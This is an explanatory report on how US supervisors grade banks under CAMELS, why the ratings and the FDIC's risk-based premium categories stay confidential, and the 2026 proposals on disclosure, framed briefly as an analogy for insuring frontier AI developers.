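# Secret bank ratings, stigma, and openly different insurance rates for AI developers

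## How supervisors grade banks and why a grade can do harm

Government agencies supervise banks by inspecting them, judging how likely they are to fail and pressing them to fix problems. In the United States, the agencies give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They supervise more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, charges riskier banks a higher premium. Both a bank's rating and its premium category are confidential.

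A government might insure frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, against catastrophic losses. If it charged developers it thought dangerous more than those it thought careful, it would have to make the same choice about whether to keep the rates secret.

### What an examiner does

Examiners may see every record a bank holds and talk to every employee, according to the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), part of its examiners' manual. In *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (2021), James Bergin and Kevin Stiroh, two Federal Reserve officials, describe how supervisors review loan files, check whether a bank has set its money-laundering filters sensibly, study its plans for a sudden loss of funding and assess its managers. Bergin and Stiroh point out that a bank can obey every statute and still take foolish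 risks, so examiners have to exercise judgment as well as check rules.

Banks must generally have a full on-site examination every 12 months. Smaller banks in good condition can wait 18 months. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for that longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets (STL.News, *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks*, 2026). At some larger, more complex or riskier banks, the examination runs all year. Near the end of an FDIC examination, the examiner in charge discusses the proposed grades with senior managers, and a regional director or deputy then approves or changes them.

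### The CAMELS scale

Bank grading is at least a century old. Bergin and Stiroh report that by 1926 the New York Fed was already sorting the 900 member banks it supervised on a basic scale. Other federal agencies had their own scales by the 1930s. After a run of bank failures in the 1970s, critics complained that the agencies could not agree on which banks needed special attention. In 1979 a joint council of regulators, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, adopted a common system with five components. The council added a sixth, for market risk, in 1996.

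- **Capital adequacy:** whether the bank has enough capital to absorb unexpected losses.
- **Asset quality:** how likely borrowers are to repay, and how well the bank manages its lending.
- **Management:** whether the board and managers can identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks.
- **Earnings:** whether profits are large and steady enough to support the business and add to capital.
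- **Liquidity:** whether the bank can find cash to meet its obligations on time and at a reasonable cost.
- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how badly a change in interest rates, exchange rates or other prices would hurt earnings or capital.

Examiners grade each component from 1 to 5 and then give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. The definitions still in use come from the text the Federal Reserve (1996) announced that December.

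| Composite grade | Condition of the bank | What supervisors do | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | Leave routine corrections to the board and managers | Best able to withstand a downturn |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses | Respond informally and in a limited way | Stable |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses that managers may be unable or unwilling to fix in time | Supervise more than normally, sometimes with enforcement action | Failure unlikely |
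| 4 | Serious financial or managerial deficiencies that nobody is resolving | Watch closely and, in most cases, take formal enforcement action | Failure a distinct possibility |
| 5 | Critically deficient, with problems beyond managers' control | Give constant attention while the bank seeks immediate outside help | Failure highly probable |

Examiners may weight the six components differently from bank to bank, so the composite is not an average, and under the 1996 text they must give Management special consideration. Banks dislike this. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a trade group, argues that Management is the most subjective component and that examiners use it to punish financially strong banks that do not follow their instructions. The regulators' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 gives the complaint some support, since it suggests that Management influenced the composite more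 than any other component did, particularly in recent years. The analysis is part of a proposal that the council published in May in the Federal Register (2026). The council would drop the special consideration and generally reserve a Management grade of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create "material financial risk", though unreliable reporting or significant lawbreaking could still lead to one.

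Banks, credit unions and supervisors then objected that the council had left that phrase undefined, according to *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026). On August 27, 2026, two of the agencies finalized a related rule about when examiners may demand corrections. The rule requires objective facts and sound reasoning but sets no numerical threshold for what counts as material, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*. A good deal of any grade is therefore opinion, and is likely to remain so. But the opinion is well informed. The Federal Register notice cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025), who found the current ratings more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. An outsider with money in a bank would have good reason to want to know its rating.

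### What a poor grade costs a bank

A bank faces consequences once its composite rating is 3 or worse. When FDIC examiners newly assign such a rating, the chief executive should receive a letter by the exit meeting. In it, the FDIC tells the bank to stabilize its risks and forbids any large change to its balance sheet, such as rapid growth, unless the regional director has no objection. A bank on the longer examination cycle goes back to yearly examinations. The bank may also lose its legal status as "well managed", a status that lets some institutions expand into new activities without asking regulators first. BPI also lists higher insurance premiums and bans on mergers among the consequences.

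Downgraded banks also lend less. The Federal Register notice cites Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found substantially lower loan growth at these banks after trying to control for other causes. Those causes are hard to rule out, because a bank in trouble would probably cut its lending whatever grade it received.

Bergin and Stiroh see two ways restrictions on a bank's activities can help. A limit on growth stops a weak bank from adding to the risk that worries the supervisor, and it gives managers a reason to fix the problem, since they want the limit lifted. Neither requires the public to know the grade, so both work even when the rating is secret.

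### Deposit insurance and the flat premium

The FDIC has insured deposits since 1934, up to a legal limit for each depositor. Banks pay premiums for this insurance, and for almost sixty years every bank paid the same rate. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, put the original rate at about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, or 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

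Suppose two banks each hold $100 million in deposits. The insurer expects to lose an average of $20,000 a year on the cautious one and $146,000 on the reckless one. If the insurer charges both 8.3 basis points, each pays $83,000 a year. The insurer breaks even, but the cautious bank pays $63,000 more than its own risk costs, and that money covers the reckless bank's shortfall, which economists call a cross-subsidy.

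The flat rate also encourages recklessness. If the cautious bank starts making riskier loans, its owners keep the extra profit in good years and its premium stays at $83,000, while other banks bear part of the loss if it fails. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the cost. Uninsured customers might have responded by moving their money elsewhere, but insured ones have little reason to check how risky their bank is.

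A wave of bank failures in the 1980s drained the insurance fund. In 1989 Congress raised premiums, set the fund's minimum size at 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and told the FDIC to study premiums that varied with risk. The FDIC reported in December 1990 that such premiums would reduce the cross-subsidy and give banks a financial reason to control their risks. Congress required risk-based premiums in a 1991 law, and the first system took effect in 1993.

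The FDIC set each bank's insurance rate mainly by two measures, its capital and its supervisory rating. It included the rating because it believed that examiners knew more about a bank's risks than anyone could learn from financial reports. A bank's rate therefore partly reflected examiners' confidential opinions, and the FDIC restricted disclosure of a bank's risk class from the start.

A bank's insurer also has more reason than an ordinary insurer to limit risk-based premiums. Garnett and colleagues note that a very high premium can help push a weak bank into failure, and the insurer then has to pay out. The early rates therefore differed by less than the risks did, so safer banks still partly subsidized weaker ones.

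### How a sound bank can fail

In a run, depositors or other funders rush to withdraw because they expect others to withdraw. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of runs in 1983. The numbers that follow come from an example with 100 depositors in Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank lends out the $100. The loans return $2 on the dollar if the bank holds them to the end, but only $1 if it has to cash them in early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits. People who dislike risk prefer this to holding the loans themselves, because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need cash early.

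If only those 25 withdraw, the bank can pay everybody what it promised. It cashes in $32 of loans to pay the 25, and the other $68 grows to $136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors $1.813.

Now let a fraction *f* of the depositors withdraw early. Each of those who wait then receives

$$\frac{2\,(1 - 1.28f)}{1 - f}$$

With 40 early withdrawals this comes to about $1.63, so waiting is still better than taking $1.28 now. With 60 it comes to $1.16, so taking the $1.28 is better. Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when 56.25 percent of depositors withdraw early. By the 79th withdrawal the bank owes $101.12 against assets worth $100, and anyone still waiting gets nothing.

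A depositor with no need for cash should therefore withdraw as soon as she expects more than about 56 of the 100 depositors to withdraw. If all such depositors expect that, they all withdraw and the bank fails. The bank was solvent, because its loans were good and it could have kept its promise to every depositor if 75 of them had waited. But it was illiquid, because its assets were not worth enough that day to pay everyone who withdrew.

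Calm also sustains itself. When depositors expect about 25 withdrawals, a rumour that raises their estimate to 27 doesn't change anyone's decision. To cause a run, something has to change nearly everyone's expectations at once. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they think other readers will believe it. A published grade of 4 would work in much the same way. Every depositor could see it and would know that the others could too, and it would come from people who had read the loan files.

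In the model, any public signal can start a run, even sunspots, but that leaves open how often panic alone brings down a sound bank. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* argues that in practice runs begin when something casts doubt on the value of a bank's assets. It adds that American runs between 1863 and 1913 typically came at the peak of the business cycle, when depositors could foresee loan defaults. If that is right, a bad official grade is more dangerous than a random scare because it is news about the assets, but the bank it brings down may well have been weak already.

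Deposit insurance removes an insured depositor's reason to withdraw just because she expects others to. She gets paid however many others withdraw, and the government can make that promise credible because it can tax. The risk of a run comes from depositors whose balances exceed the insured limit, as an extension of Diamond's figures shows. Suppose 50 of the 75 patient depositors are insured and leave their money in the bank whatever they hear. At most 50 people will then withdraw early, which is below the tipping point, so a run cannot start. If only 30 are insured, as many as 70 may withdraw early, which is enough to start a run.

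Insurance has therefore not ended runs. Athreya (2023), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used the same model to explain the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. The bank quickly collapsed, and Signature Bank failed two days later.

### Stigma and supervisory candor

A grade can also hurt a bank slowly, through stigma. Stigma is the penalty a firm suffers, or expects, because outsiders read an official charge, loan or label as a sign of weakness or danger. A lender might ask for a higher interest rate, or a large customer might move its accounts. A bank that fears the label may refuse help it needs, even if outsiders would not have cared.

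Supervisory candor is the willingness of firms to tell supervisors the truth, and of supervisors to record harsh judgments. Examiners have the legal power to see everything, but they learn faster when managers volunteer what is wrong. Managers would have reason to volunteer less if they expected the findings to appear in the press, and an examiner who expected a grade of 4 to cause a run on the bank might give it a 3 instead. The FDIC tells managers their bank's grades because it wants a fuller discussion of the findings, and it reminds them that the grades are confidential.

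The three main reasons for keeping supervisors' judgments secret are runs, stigma and candor. Bergin and Stiroh touch on runs when they explain that disclosing a funding problem could make it worse, and on candor when they explain that supervisors combine complete access to a firm with judgments that are necessarily subjective. They also mention trade secrets. The argument from runs applies only to a firm whose funders can demand their money at once. The argument from stigma applies to any firm that outsiders can treat worse, and the argument from candor applies to any firm that a supervisor relies on to be frank.

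## The CAMELS rating: who may see it and why

A bank's supervisors, directors and senior managers know its CAMELS rating, but hardly anyone else is allowed to. Supervisors at first kept the ratings even from the banks they rated, according to Tahyar's *Are Banking Regulators Special?* (2018). Aaron Klein dates the change to 1997 in Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*.

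### How the law keeps a rating secret

The agencies' main legal claim is that they own the rating, because under their regulations an examination report, including the rating, belongs to the agency that issued it. Without written permission, the bank may not show any part of its copy to outsiders, except for a short list of people such as its lawyers and auditors. It may not describe the findings either, so a bank cannot tell customers that its examiners were pleased. The *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, summarizes these rules. The OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks, and the OTS (Office of Thrift Supervision) supervised savings associations until 2011.

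The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to ask a federal agency for its records. Congress exempted matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" on financial institutions, and Tahyar notes that the banking regulators wrote those words themselves. The exemption lets an agency refuse a newspaper's request for a bank's rating. It does not stop the bank from telling the newspaper, so the agencies also need the claim of ownership. Courts also recognize a bank examiner's privilege, which keeps examination reports from people suing a bank.

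The threat of prison comes from section 641 of the federal criminal code, a general law against stealing government property. It covers anyone who, without authority, sells or conveys a record or "thing of value" belonging to the United States. If the report belongs to the agency, a banker who gives it to an outsider without permission has arguably conveyed government property. The agencies warned in 2005 that a banker who did this might face criminal penalties.

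Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk, a firm that advises large banks, thinks this is a weak legal basis. A federal statute makes it a crime for examiners to disclose what they find, but she argues that no federal statute explicitly forbids anyone else to disclose a rating. The agencies first claimed ownership in a late-1960s regulation, after Congress had passed the Freedom of Information Act. They based the claim on the general property law, and she suspects they did so because they had no other law to use.

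The OCC (2026) now shares some of these doubts. In August it proposed to delete the criminal warning from its rules, partly because of two court cases, *Kelly v. United States* (2020) and *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). In the second case the Justice Department argued that confidential government information normally counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency holding it. Information that matters to an agency only as a regulator would usually not qualify, and a bank's rating looks like such information. The OCC also proposed to narrow its ownership claim to records that it holds or whose further disclosure it restricts.

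A bank would still not be free to publish its rating. The OCC would keep the prohibition and its ordinary enforcement powers, and it could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors. Even where the criminal law is doubtful, a bank has good reasons to obey its supervisor, which can fine it, remove its officers and decide its next rating. Tahyar observes that banks rarely appeal against a rating because the appeal goes to the agency that gave it.

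### Why banks with good ratings must keep quiet

Directors and officers liability insurance pays when somebody sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. In the early 2000s some insurers began asking banks for their CAMELS ratings before selling them this cover, and a few required them. The agencies responded with the 2005 advisory, which told banks to refuse and to offer public material instead, such as quarterly financial reports, securities filings, credit ratings from private firms and any published enforcement orders. The agencies also asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, to help tell insurers to stop asking.

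The agencies relied on the law and gave no economic reason. Unraveling is a better reason than the fear of runs. It happens when good firms disclose voluntarily and all others are forced to follow, because silence is read as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this logic in separate papers in 1981. The fear of runs does not apply directly, since an insurer has no deposit to withdraw and a bank with a rating of 1 could only gain by showing it.

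Suppose an insurer covers the directors of 100 banks. Sixty are rated 1, 25 are rated 2, ten are rated 3, four are rated 4 and one is rated 5. The insurer expects claims of $20,000 a year from a bank rated 1, and the figure doubles with each worse rating, reaching $320,000 for the bank rated 5. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the insurer's costs and profit.

An insurer that cannot see the ratings charges every bank the average, $39,600. A bank rated 1 can cut its premium to $20,000 by showing its report, so all 60 of them do. Banks rated 2 don't disclose yet, because they would pay $40,000, slightly more than they pay now. But the insurer now knows that none of the 40 remaining banks is rated 1, so it raises their premium to $69,000. Banks rated 2 can then save money by disclosing, and when they do, the premium rises again for the rest.

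| Round | Silent banks | Premium for a silent bank | Banks that now gain by disclosing | Their premium if they disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $39,600 | Rated 1 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 40 | $69,000 | Rated 2 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 15 | $117,333 | Rated 3 | $80,000 |
| 4 | 5 | $192,000 | Rated 4 | $160,000 |
| 5 | 1 | $320,000 | None | – |

The last bank never shows its report, and the insurer knows its rating anyway. Nobody forced any bank to disclose.

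The chain of disclosures holds only if the insurer knows that every bank has a rating it could show, and if proof is easy to provide and hard to fake. CAMELS ratings have met these conditions well, at least since banks began learning their own ratings. A bank rated 1 might still keep its rating private because ratings change. If it shows its report this year and refuses next year, everyone will guess that its rating got worse.

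A ban stops the process before the first round, because when no bank may show its rating, an insurer learns nothing from silence. A government that wants to hide the rating of the one bank rated 5 therefore also has to stop the 60 rated 1 from showing theirs. The ban has to cover hints too, or a good bank could get the same result by saying that its examination went well. The drawback is that the insurer has to work from public figures. To the extent that those leave out what examiners know, careful banks subsidize careless ones, as they did under flat deposit insurance premiums.

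Even with the ban, something like unraveling can happen when companies disclose related information. Tahyar cites a study of what 60 financial holding companies told investors between 2005 and 2017. Nearly all of them disclosed that they were "well capitalized", but many did not disclose whether they were "well managed", which depends partly on confidential ratings. An investor might take the omission as a bad sign. But the Federal Reserve treats a failure to be well managed as confidential, so some companies may have left out their status just to be cautious. This makes it harder for investors to tell which companies were not well managed.

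### What outsiders would learn from a rating

Keeping a rating secret matters only if it contains information that investors lack. Allen Berger and Sally Davies tested whether it does in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations* (1998). They used an event study, which checks whether a firm's share price moves abnormally around an event, in this case an examination whose result was secret. They found that downgrades revealed unfavorable private information about a bank, which was then reflected in its parent company's share price. Upgrades had no comparable effect. They attributed this to managers announcing good news themselves and leaving bad news for examiners to find. Investors could learn of a downgrade indirectly, for example when a bank set aside more money for bad loans.

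Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and colleagues studied bonds instead, in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001). They chose bonds whose holders are paid after depositors if a bank fails, because those investors have the most reason to worry about failure. They estimated the part of each rating that outsiders could not have worked out from public information, and found that it predicted later changes in the bonds' prices, mainly when the news was bad. Prices took several months to fully reflect this information.

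But ratings become less useful as they age. In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared CAMEL ratings (the scale before the sixth component was added) with a statistical model that used banks' financial reports. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted its survival better than the rating did. In *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (1999), Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found that ratings stayed useful for longer, between six and twelve quarters. But they used an easier test, whether an old rating still added anything to the public figures, which a rating can do even when it predicts less well than a model.

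Banks wait so long between examinations that a published rating would often be more than two quarters old. Depositors might panic over problems that a bank had already fixed, or feel reassured by a rating of 2 that was no longer accurate. A publication date would help careful readers, though probably not during a bank run.

These studies also measured ratings that examiners wrote in secret, and published ones might be less frank.

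### The argument over publication

Klein argues that supervisors should publish every bank's composite rating. He starts from a figure the FDIC already published each quarter, the combined assets of all banks rated 4 or 5, which was $49 billion when he wrote. Each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion in assets, so downgrading one of them to a 4 would have raised the total to over $349 billion, and readers could have worked out which bank was responsible.

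The same method works for some smaller banks. Klein found only one bank with assets between $80 billion and $90 billion. Where several banks were of similar size, he expected the healthy ones to restate their strength until the downgraded one stood out, which is another form of unraveling. There were enough banks of each size to conceal a downgraded one only below about $50 billion. The largest banks therefore already had less secrecy than small ones, and Klein would remove the difference by publishing every bank's rating.

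That argument shows that the rules were uneven, but not which way to even them out. The FDIC could equally have stopped publishing the total, which revealed only a fall to 4 or 5, some weeks late. Publishing every composite rating would also reveal whether a bank was rated 1, 2 or 3, for thousands of banks whose depositors had never seen an official opinion of them.

Klein also argues that if the government thinks a bank is close to collapse, people who deal with it ought to know, and that they would benefit from knowing when a bank is in excellent condition. He adds that publishing ratings would make supervisors defend their judgments in public.

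After the bank failures of 2023, William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC in the early 1980s, argued in The Hill that the ratings should stay confidential (*Why regulators’ confidential bank ratings should not be public information*). He recalls that the agencies discussed publishing the original ratings at length and decided against it. He argues that a rating may be wrong, that fear of the damage from publication would make examiners lenient, especially toward large banks, and that publication might set off a general panic.

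Isaac's main concern is giving supervisors enough time, because with it they can often repair a weak bank. He says that roughly half of all banks rated 5 eventually recover. If that is right, publishing a 5 could destroy many banks that would have survived. Isaac gives no data for the figure, and much depends on how those banks recovered and what the delay cost when banks did not recover. His objection to publishing the worst ratings is still serious, because a run could cause the failure that the rating predicts.

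His own solution is to publish the facts behind a rating, including enforcement orders, and keep the rating itself secret. Readers who can work out the rating from the facts still have the same reason to panic, and those who cannot are missing something they would want to know. But Diamond's account offers a defense, because a run needs a signal that nearly everyone sees at once. A long financial report reaches few depositors, and they will disagree about what it means. Depositors can much more easily act together on a single official number from 1 to 5.

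Klein also offers evidence that the feared harms are exaggerated. He cites Feldman, Jagtiani and Schmidt, who found no loss of supervisory effectiveness after the agencies began telling banks their own ratings. That is weak evidence about publication, because managers might be much less frank with examiners if depositors were going to know the rating too. Klein also cites Jordan, Peek and Rosengren at the Boston Federal Reserve, who found that disclosure at troubled American banks had not been destabilizing. But they studied published enforcement actions, which applied to only some banks and did not include a rating.

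His last answer to the fear of runs is that after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act the government had a new procedure for closing a large failing firm, so it could let one fail. In March 2023 the government protected all depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with deposits above the insured limit, because it feared that the runs would spread. This makes it hard to assume that officials would accept a run they had started by publishing a rating.

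The risk of runs is a strong reason to keep ratings of 4 and 5 secret at banks with many uninsured depositors, and a much weaker reason for secrecy in other cases. The argument from stigma is more mixed. The OCC worries that disclosure would drive away a bank's customers, investors and business partners, and for a poorly rated bank it probably would. But some of that business would move to well-rated banks, which might have been losing it because of unfounded suspicion. Publication would therefore shift some of the harm from one bank to another, and the total could rise or fall.

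Candor is the hardest reason for secrecy to test, because no American supervisor has routinely published ratings. Isaac knows how examiners work, but he is also defending a choice his generation of regulators made.

### The ratings of Silicon Valley Bank

On April 28, 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank and released ratings that would normally have stayed secret. The bank had held a composite rating of 2 until August 2022, when supervisors downgraded it to 3. A 3 is supposed to mean that failure is unlikely, but the bank failed less than seven months later.

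Supervisors had seen some of the trouble. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In several examinations, supervisors had found weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk. They planned to lower the related rating, but the bank failed before they did.

A depositor who could have looked up the rating in early 2022 would have seen a 2 and been falsely reassured. But publication would also have let outsiders challenge the rating, which they couldn't do while it was secret. The bank's public accounts showed large losses on its bonds that it had not yet had to recognize, and an analyst who compared those losses with an official 2 could have asked the Federal Reserve to explain the rating.

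The August downgrade is harder to judge, because the release doesn't show what would have happened if the downgrade had been public. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, so a public fall to 3 might have started the run in 2022, when the losses were smaller. It might instead have pushed managers to raise capital in time.

This bank's case does bear on Isaac's argument about candor, because he expects publication to make examiners lenient. Examiners were lenient here even though the rating was secret, so secrecy was not enough to produce a harsh rating. They may have been slow, or they may have been wrong about the risk. Either way, the fault lasted longer because no outsider could challenge it.

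### What regulators proposed in 2026

In May 2026 the agencies proposed the new rating definitions described in the previous section. They agreed on the direction but not on all the details. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, wanted ratings to depend less on a bank's procedures and more on its financial condition, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, complained that the draft would still let examiners count the same weakness twice, once in a financial component and again under Management. The agencies took comments until August 17.

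The rewrite would leave ratings confidential, but it could make that confidentiality matter less. If ratings depend more on a bank's finances and less on examiners' unpublished opinions of its managers and controls, outsiders should be able to guess the ratings more accurately from published accounts.

Two other proposals deal with secrecy directly. The FDIC published its proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), on June 30, and the OCC published its own on August 5. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had criticized the existing restrictions in January. Senator Bill Hagerty had urged the agencies to let banks share records under confidentiality agreements, including with members of Congress.

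Both proposals would let banks share confidential supervisory information with more people without first asking their supervisor. This information consists of ratings, examination reports and related records that a bank may disclose only as its supervisor's rules allow.

| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | Yes | Yes |
| Service providers | Yes, including many financial technology firms | Yes, if incorporated in the United States and in need of the information |
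| Future senior executives | Those with a job offer | Candidates, one at a time for each post, with the board's approval |
| Majority shareholder | Yes | Under consideration |
| Possible merger partners | Other insured banks, normally three at most in five years | Three at most for each deal |
| Nonprofits and trade associations | No, but the FDIC asked for views | Yes, for research on combined data or for advocacy |

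A bank could share its rating only for a proper purpose. Most recipients outside the bank's corporate group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

The practical gain looks modest. The FDIC received about 2,900 requests to disclose confidential information over ten years and estimates that 655 of them, or 23 percent, would have been unnecessary under its proposal. It estimates that all banks together would save $19,807 a year, though it thinks it may have undercounted. Banks would also avoid a wait that can average up to two weeks, which may matter more than the money during a merger.

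Before taking over a bank, a buyer wants to know its rating and what supervisors think is wrong with it, and the OCC wants buyers who can fix the problems. But the OCC would forbid the two sides to mention this information in their contract. Otherwise a buyer could make the deal depend on the bank's next rating, and the examiner would know that a 3 would cancel the sale. That would put pressure on the examiner, though less than Isaac fears from publication.

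The proposals would also partly bring back the problem of 2005. At present a bank that refuses to show its report can truthfully say that it needs permission. If it could share the report freely with a merger partner or service provider, they might take a refusal as a sign of a bad report. The OCC asked for comments on whether its safeguards would stop service providers from demanding supervisory records as a condition of doing business, and it worried that banks might press one another for them. Confidentiality agreements would limit how many parties learn what the records contain, but they would not prevent the pressure on banks to share them.

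Liability insurers, who started the dispute in 2005, do not clearly fit either agency's definition of a service provider. The FDIC's definition covers companies that help a bank serve its customers, advise it on its management or supply its technology. The OCC's definition covers companies a bank hires for specialized work connected with its operations, but excludes financial counterparties. A company that insures the bank's directors would probably still need the relevant agency's permission to see a rating.

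Both agencies accepted comments until October 5, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026), so neither had a final rule in early October. Meanwhile, the bank regulators were tightening other rules. In July they said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data and would tell banks within 72 hours if anyone compromised it (Sanneh, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, 2026).

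Very little would change for the general public. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the two proposals a modernization of the rules "rather than a retreat from supervisory confidentiality". Depositors would still have no right to see a bank's composite rating, its six component ratings, its examination reports or its supervisors' letters, and the bank still could not publish them, even if they were good. The public could still read the bank's financial reports and any final enforcement orders that the law requires the agencies to publish.

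The public's only real chance to see these records would come after 25 years. The FDIC would then generally let a bank disclose its old records, subject to privacy and trade secret laws, and the OCC would generally release them to anyone who asked unless it found good cause to refuse. A rating from 2026 could become public in 2051.

If ratings lose most of their value within three years, runs and stigma can hardly justify a 25-year wait. The need for candor could justify more of it, since an examiner or manager might worry about how a frank exchange would look later in the same career. The OCC gives this as one of its reasons, because most of the people involved will have left after 25 years. It has asked whether a different limit would strike a better balance. A ten-year limit would protect banks from runs about as well, and would let outsiders check examiners' work while some of those examiners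 were still doing the job.

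## Deposit insurance premiums: a price that must not be disclosed

The FDIC invoices each insured bank for deposit insurance every quarter. The amount depends partly on the bank's CAMELS rating, which the bank must keep secret. Because the FDIC publishes how it calculates the amount, someone who knew a bank's amount could try to work out its rating. The FDIC therefore also restricts what a bank may reveal about its place in the pricing system.

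### The nine-cell matrix of 1993

When risk-based premiums began in 1993, the FDIC sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by supervisory rating. The capital group came from figures in banks' regular financial reports. The supervisory group normally followed the composite rating, although the FDIC could take other information into account. Garnett and colleagues give the resulting rates, in basis points of a bank's domestic deposits:

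| Capital | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

A well-capitalized bank with $1 billion of deposits paid $2.3 million a year if it was rated 1 or 2, and $2.6 million if it was rated 3. The worst banks paid only about a third more than the best. The range was narrow partly because the FDIC had to rebuild the insurance fund. Most banks were well capitalized and rated 1 or 2, so most of the money had to come from them.

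The FDIC considered charging the safest banks a lower rate. It received 108 letters on the idea, and most of the writers were in favor, but they disagreed on which banks should qualify, and a discount for some banks would have raised the rate for all the others. Some commenters also wanted the FDIC to ignore examiners' opinions and use only objective figures. The FDIC kept the opinions but gave capital equal prominence, so that a weak bank that raised more capital would get an immediate reward.

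The three rates in each row of the table differ, so an outsider who worked out a bank's capital group from its financial reports and then learned its rate would have known whether its rating was 1–2, 3, or 4–5.

### Ten years of free insurance

In 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-managed, well-capitalized banks as long as the insurance fund stayed at or above its target. For almost ten years more than 95 percent of banks paid nothing. A bank rated 1 and a somewhat riskier bank rated 2 again paid the same rate, as all banks had before 1993.

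The FDIC's disclosure restrictions had been in place since 1993, but they did not preserve the differences between banks' premiums. Anyone could see that premiums had collapsed, because the law showed that healthy banks paid nothing, so the restrictions hid only which banks were still paying.

Paying a premium had become more damaging to reveal, because nearly every bank paid zero and any premium marked a bank as one of the few that worried its supervisors. A well-capitalized bank avoided the premium only if its supervisors thought well of it, so readers who learned that it paid one could have concluded that its rating was 3 or worse. If there had been many rates separated by small steps, a slightly higher premium would have suggested only a slightly higher risk.

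### The four categories of 2007

Congress lifted the restriction in 2006. In the FDIC's *Assessments* (2006), a rule that took effect in January 2007, the agency merged the nine cells into four risk categories. This table gives the category and rate for each combination of capital and rating:

| Capital | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | I: 5 to 7 | II: 10 | III: 28 |
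| Adequately capitalized | II: 10 | II: 10 | III: 28 |
| Undercapitalized | III: 28 | III: 28 | IV: 43 |

About 95 percent of banks belonged in Category I, so the FDIC also had to distinguish among banks within it. It averaged each bank's six component grades, giving Capital and Management the most weight, and combined the average with financial ratios. For large banks with rated long-term debt, it used the debt ratings instead of the ratios. Using mid-2006 figures, it calculated that about 45 percent of the established banks in the category would pay the minimum rate and about 5 percent the maximum.

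The gap between that minimum and maximum was 2 basis points, or $200,000 a year on $1 billion of deposits. The FDIC acknowledged that its loss records supported a wider gap. Several commenters, including trade groups, still wanted it narrowed or eliminated, while others asked to widen it to 3 basis points. Keeping each bank's rate confidential had not stopped the industry from lobbying against price differences.

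Weak banks faced much larger differences in rates. When a well-capitalized bank's rating worsened from 3 to 4, its rate rose from 10 basis points to 28, which cost it another $1.8 million a year on $1 billion of deposits. The highest rate was more than eight times the lowest.

The range of FDIC premiums was therefore narrow in 1993, almost nonexistent for the next decade and wide from 2007, while banks' categories stayed confidential throughout. The fund's need for money and the limits set by Congress explain those changes much better than secrecy does. Secrecy may still have made the 2007 range easier to adopt, because officials would have hesitated to charge a rate of 43 basis points if they expected its publication to start a run. The FDIC's history can't settle that, because it includes no period when the categories were published.

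### How the FDIC prices a small bank today

The FDIC abolished the categories for most small banks in 2016. Under the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), a small bank that has had federal insurance for at least five years pays a rate that comes from a statistical model of its chance of failing within three years. The FDIC's *§ 327.16*, the regulation that contains the formula, uses seven financial ratios and the bank's average component grade:

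$$\text{rate} = u + m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + \dots + m_7x_7 + m_c\,\bar{c}$$

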